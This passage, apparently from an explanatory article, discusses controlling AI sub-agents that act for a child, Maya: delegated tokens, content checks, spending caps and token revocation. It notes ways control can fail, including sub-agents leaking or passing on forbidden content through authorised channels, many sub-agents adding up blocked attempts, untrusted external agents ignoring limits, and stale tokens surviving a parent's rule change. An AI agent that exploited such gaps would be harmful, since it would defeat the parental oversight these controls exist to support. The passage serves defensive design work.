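Repeated attempts add up in the same way. If ten sub-agents each stop after one blocked betting site, they have still tried ten sites between them, so the provider should apply its limit on attempts to the whole task.

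### What a token can't control

A sub-agent can stay within the permissions in its token and still send Maya something her parents have forbidden. If she asks for a summary of Saturday's football, the sub-agent needs permission to send text back to her main agent, and that permission lets it send betting odds as well as the match report.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a closely related result about private data. Attenuation can stop a sub-agent from sending data to an unauthorised destination or giving itself more authority. But a system that checks only permissions, and not what or how much an agent sends, cannot prevent a leak through an authorised channel that outsiders can observe. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends checking content as well. The proof doesn't apply directly to Maya's problem, which is forbidden material coming in, but the remedy does. Her provider should check every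 sub-agent's answer against her rules before she or her main agent receives it.

Vague rules are also harder to apply consistently when several agents interpret them. Suppose Maya's parents forbid anything "too violent", and three sub-agents running on different models find the same borderline video. If each has an independent 30% chance of judging it acceptable, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will include it. Their errors would probably overlap, which would lower that figure. Sending all borderline material to one reviewing model would still be better, because the rule applied to Maya wouldn't depend on which sub-agent did the work.

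A token also works only if the service that receives it checks it honestly. Niyikiza assumes this and says the system offers no protection otherwise. An unlicensed casino has no reason to enforce a limit in the token that Daniel's agent presents. Many betting pages are also public, so a sub-agent can read them without presenting a token.

Maya's provider can run the same policy check on its own sub-agents' actions as on the main agent's. It has much less control over another company's sub-agent, which could use its own browser and accounts. The provider should give restricted tasks only to companies that have agreed to enforce the restrictions, and should make the final payment itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the individual tools for identity and permission as mature, and examines whether they can be combined to govern agents nobody trusts.

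### When a parent changes a rule mid-task

Suppose Maya's three sub-agents start work at 19:00 with tokens that last until 21:00. At 19:30, her mother learns that one of the shops sells vapes and blocks it. The block takes effect at once in her mother's settings, but a shop that checks tokens without contacting the provider will keep accepting the old ones for another 90 minutes.

Jones and colleagues explain that token exchange does not, by default, create a close link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first may leave the second valid. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of his specification and recommends short token lifetimes. He describes the loss of control as a tradeoff for being able to check tokens offline.

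Birgisson and colleagues list four general approaches: making tokens very short-lived, requiring recent proof that they are still valid, checking an outside record such as a list of revoked tokens, and splitting a credential into parts that the holder must collect again. The choice is mostly between delay and extra traffic. If tokens lasted five minutes, the mother's change would reach the shops within five minutes, and three sub-agents working for two hours would need 72 tokens in total. One-minute tokens would cut the maximum delay to one minute but raise the total to 360.

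That is a small burden for computers, but if the provider's server failed, every task would soon stop. The inconvenience is worth accepting for purchases, so the provider could require a fresh check before each payment and use longer-lasting tokens for reading library catalogues or train timetables.

Cancelling one token should also cancel every token derived from it. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes doing this in real time through cascading revocation. Such revocation needs care when several people share a sub-agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that cancels one link between agents but keeps a shared agent available while another valid route to it remains. Maya's younger brother could therefore keep using the family's shopping assistant after their mother stopped Maya's task. But if the remaining route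 came from their father, the assistant must not use his authority to finish Maya's order, or it would become a confused deputy again.

Revocation can't undo past actions. Suppose the mother cuts the weekly cap from £30 to £10 when Maya has spent £12 and a sub-agent has reserved £9 for the present. The shared counter should cancel the reservation if the payment hasn't gone through, and refuse further purchases until Monday. It can't recover the £12, though the provider could offer to cancel any order the shop hasn't sent. If the provider had split the budget among the sub-agents instead, it would have to contact every one that still had money to spend.

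Loosening a rule takes longer under Hassan's draft, because no agent in a chain may widen the permissions it received. If the mother raises the cap to £40, the provider has to start a new chain with her approval, and sub-agents keep the old limit until they receive new tokens. That delay is harmless for a spending cap, but it would matter more if she had just unblocked a health site that Maya needed that evening. The provider should therefore replace the tokens immediately instead of waiting for them to expire.
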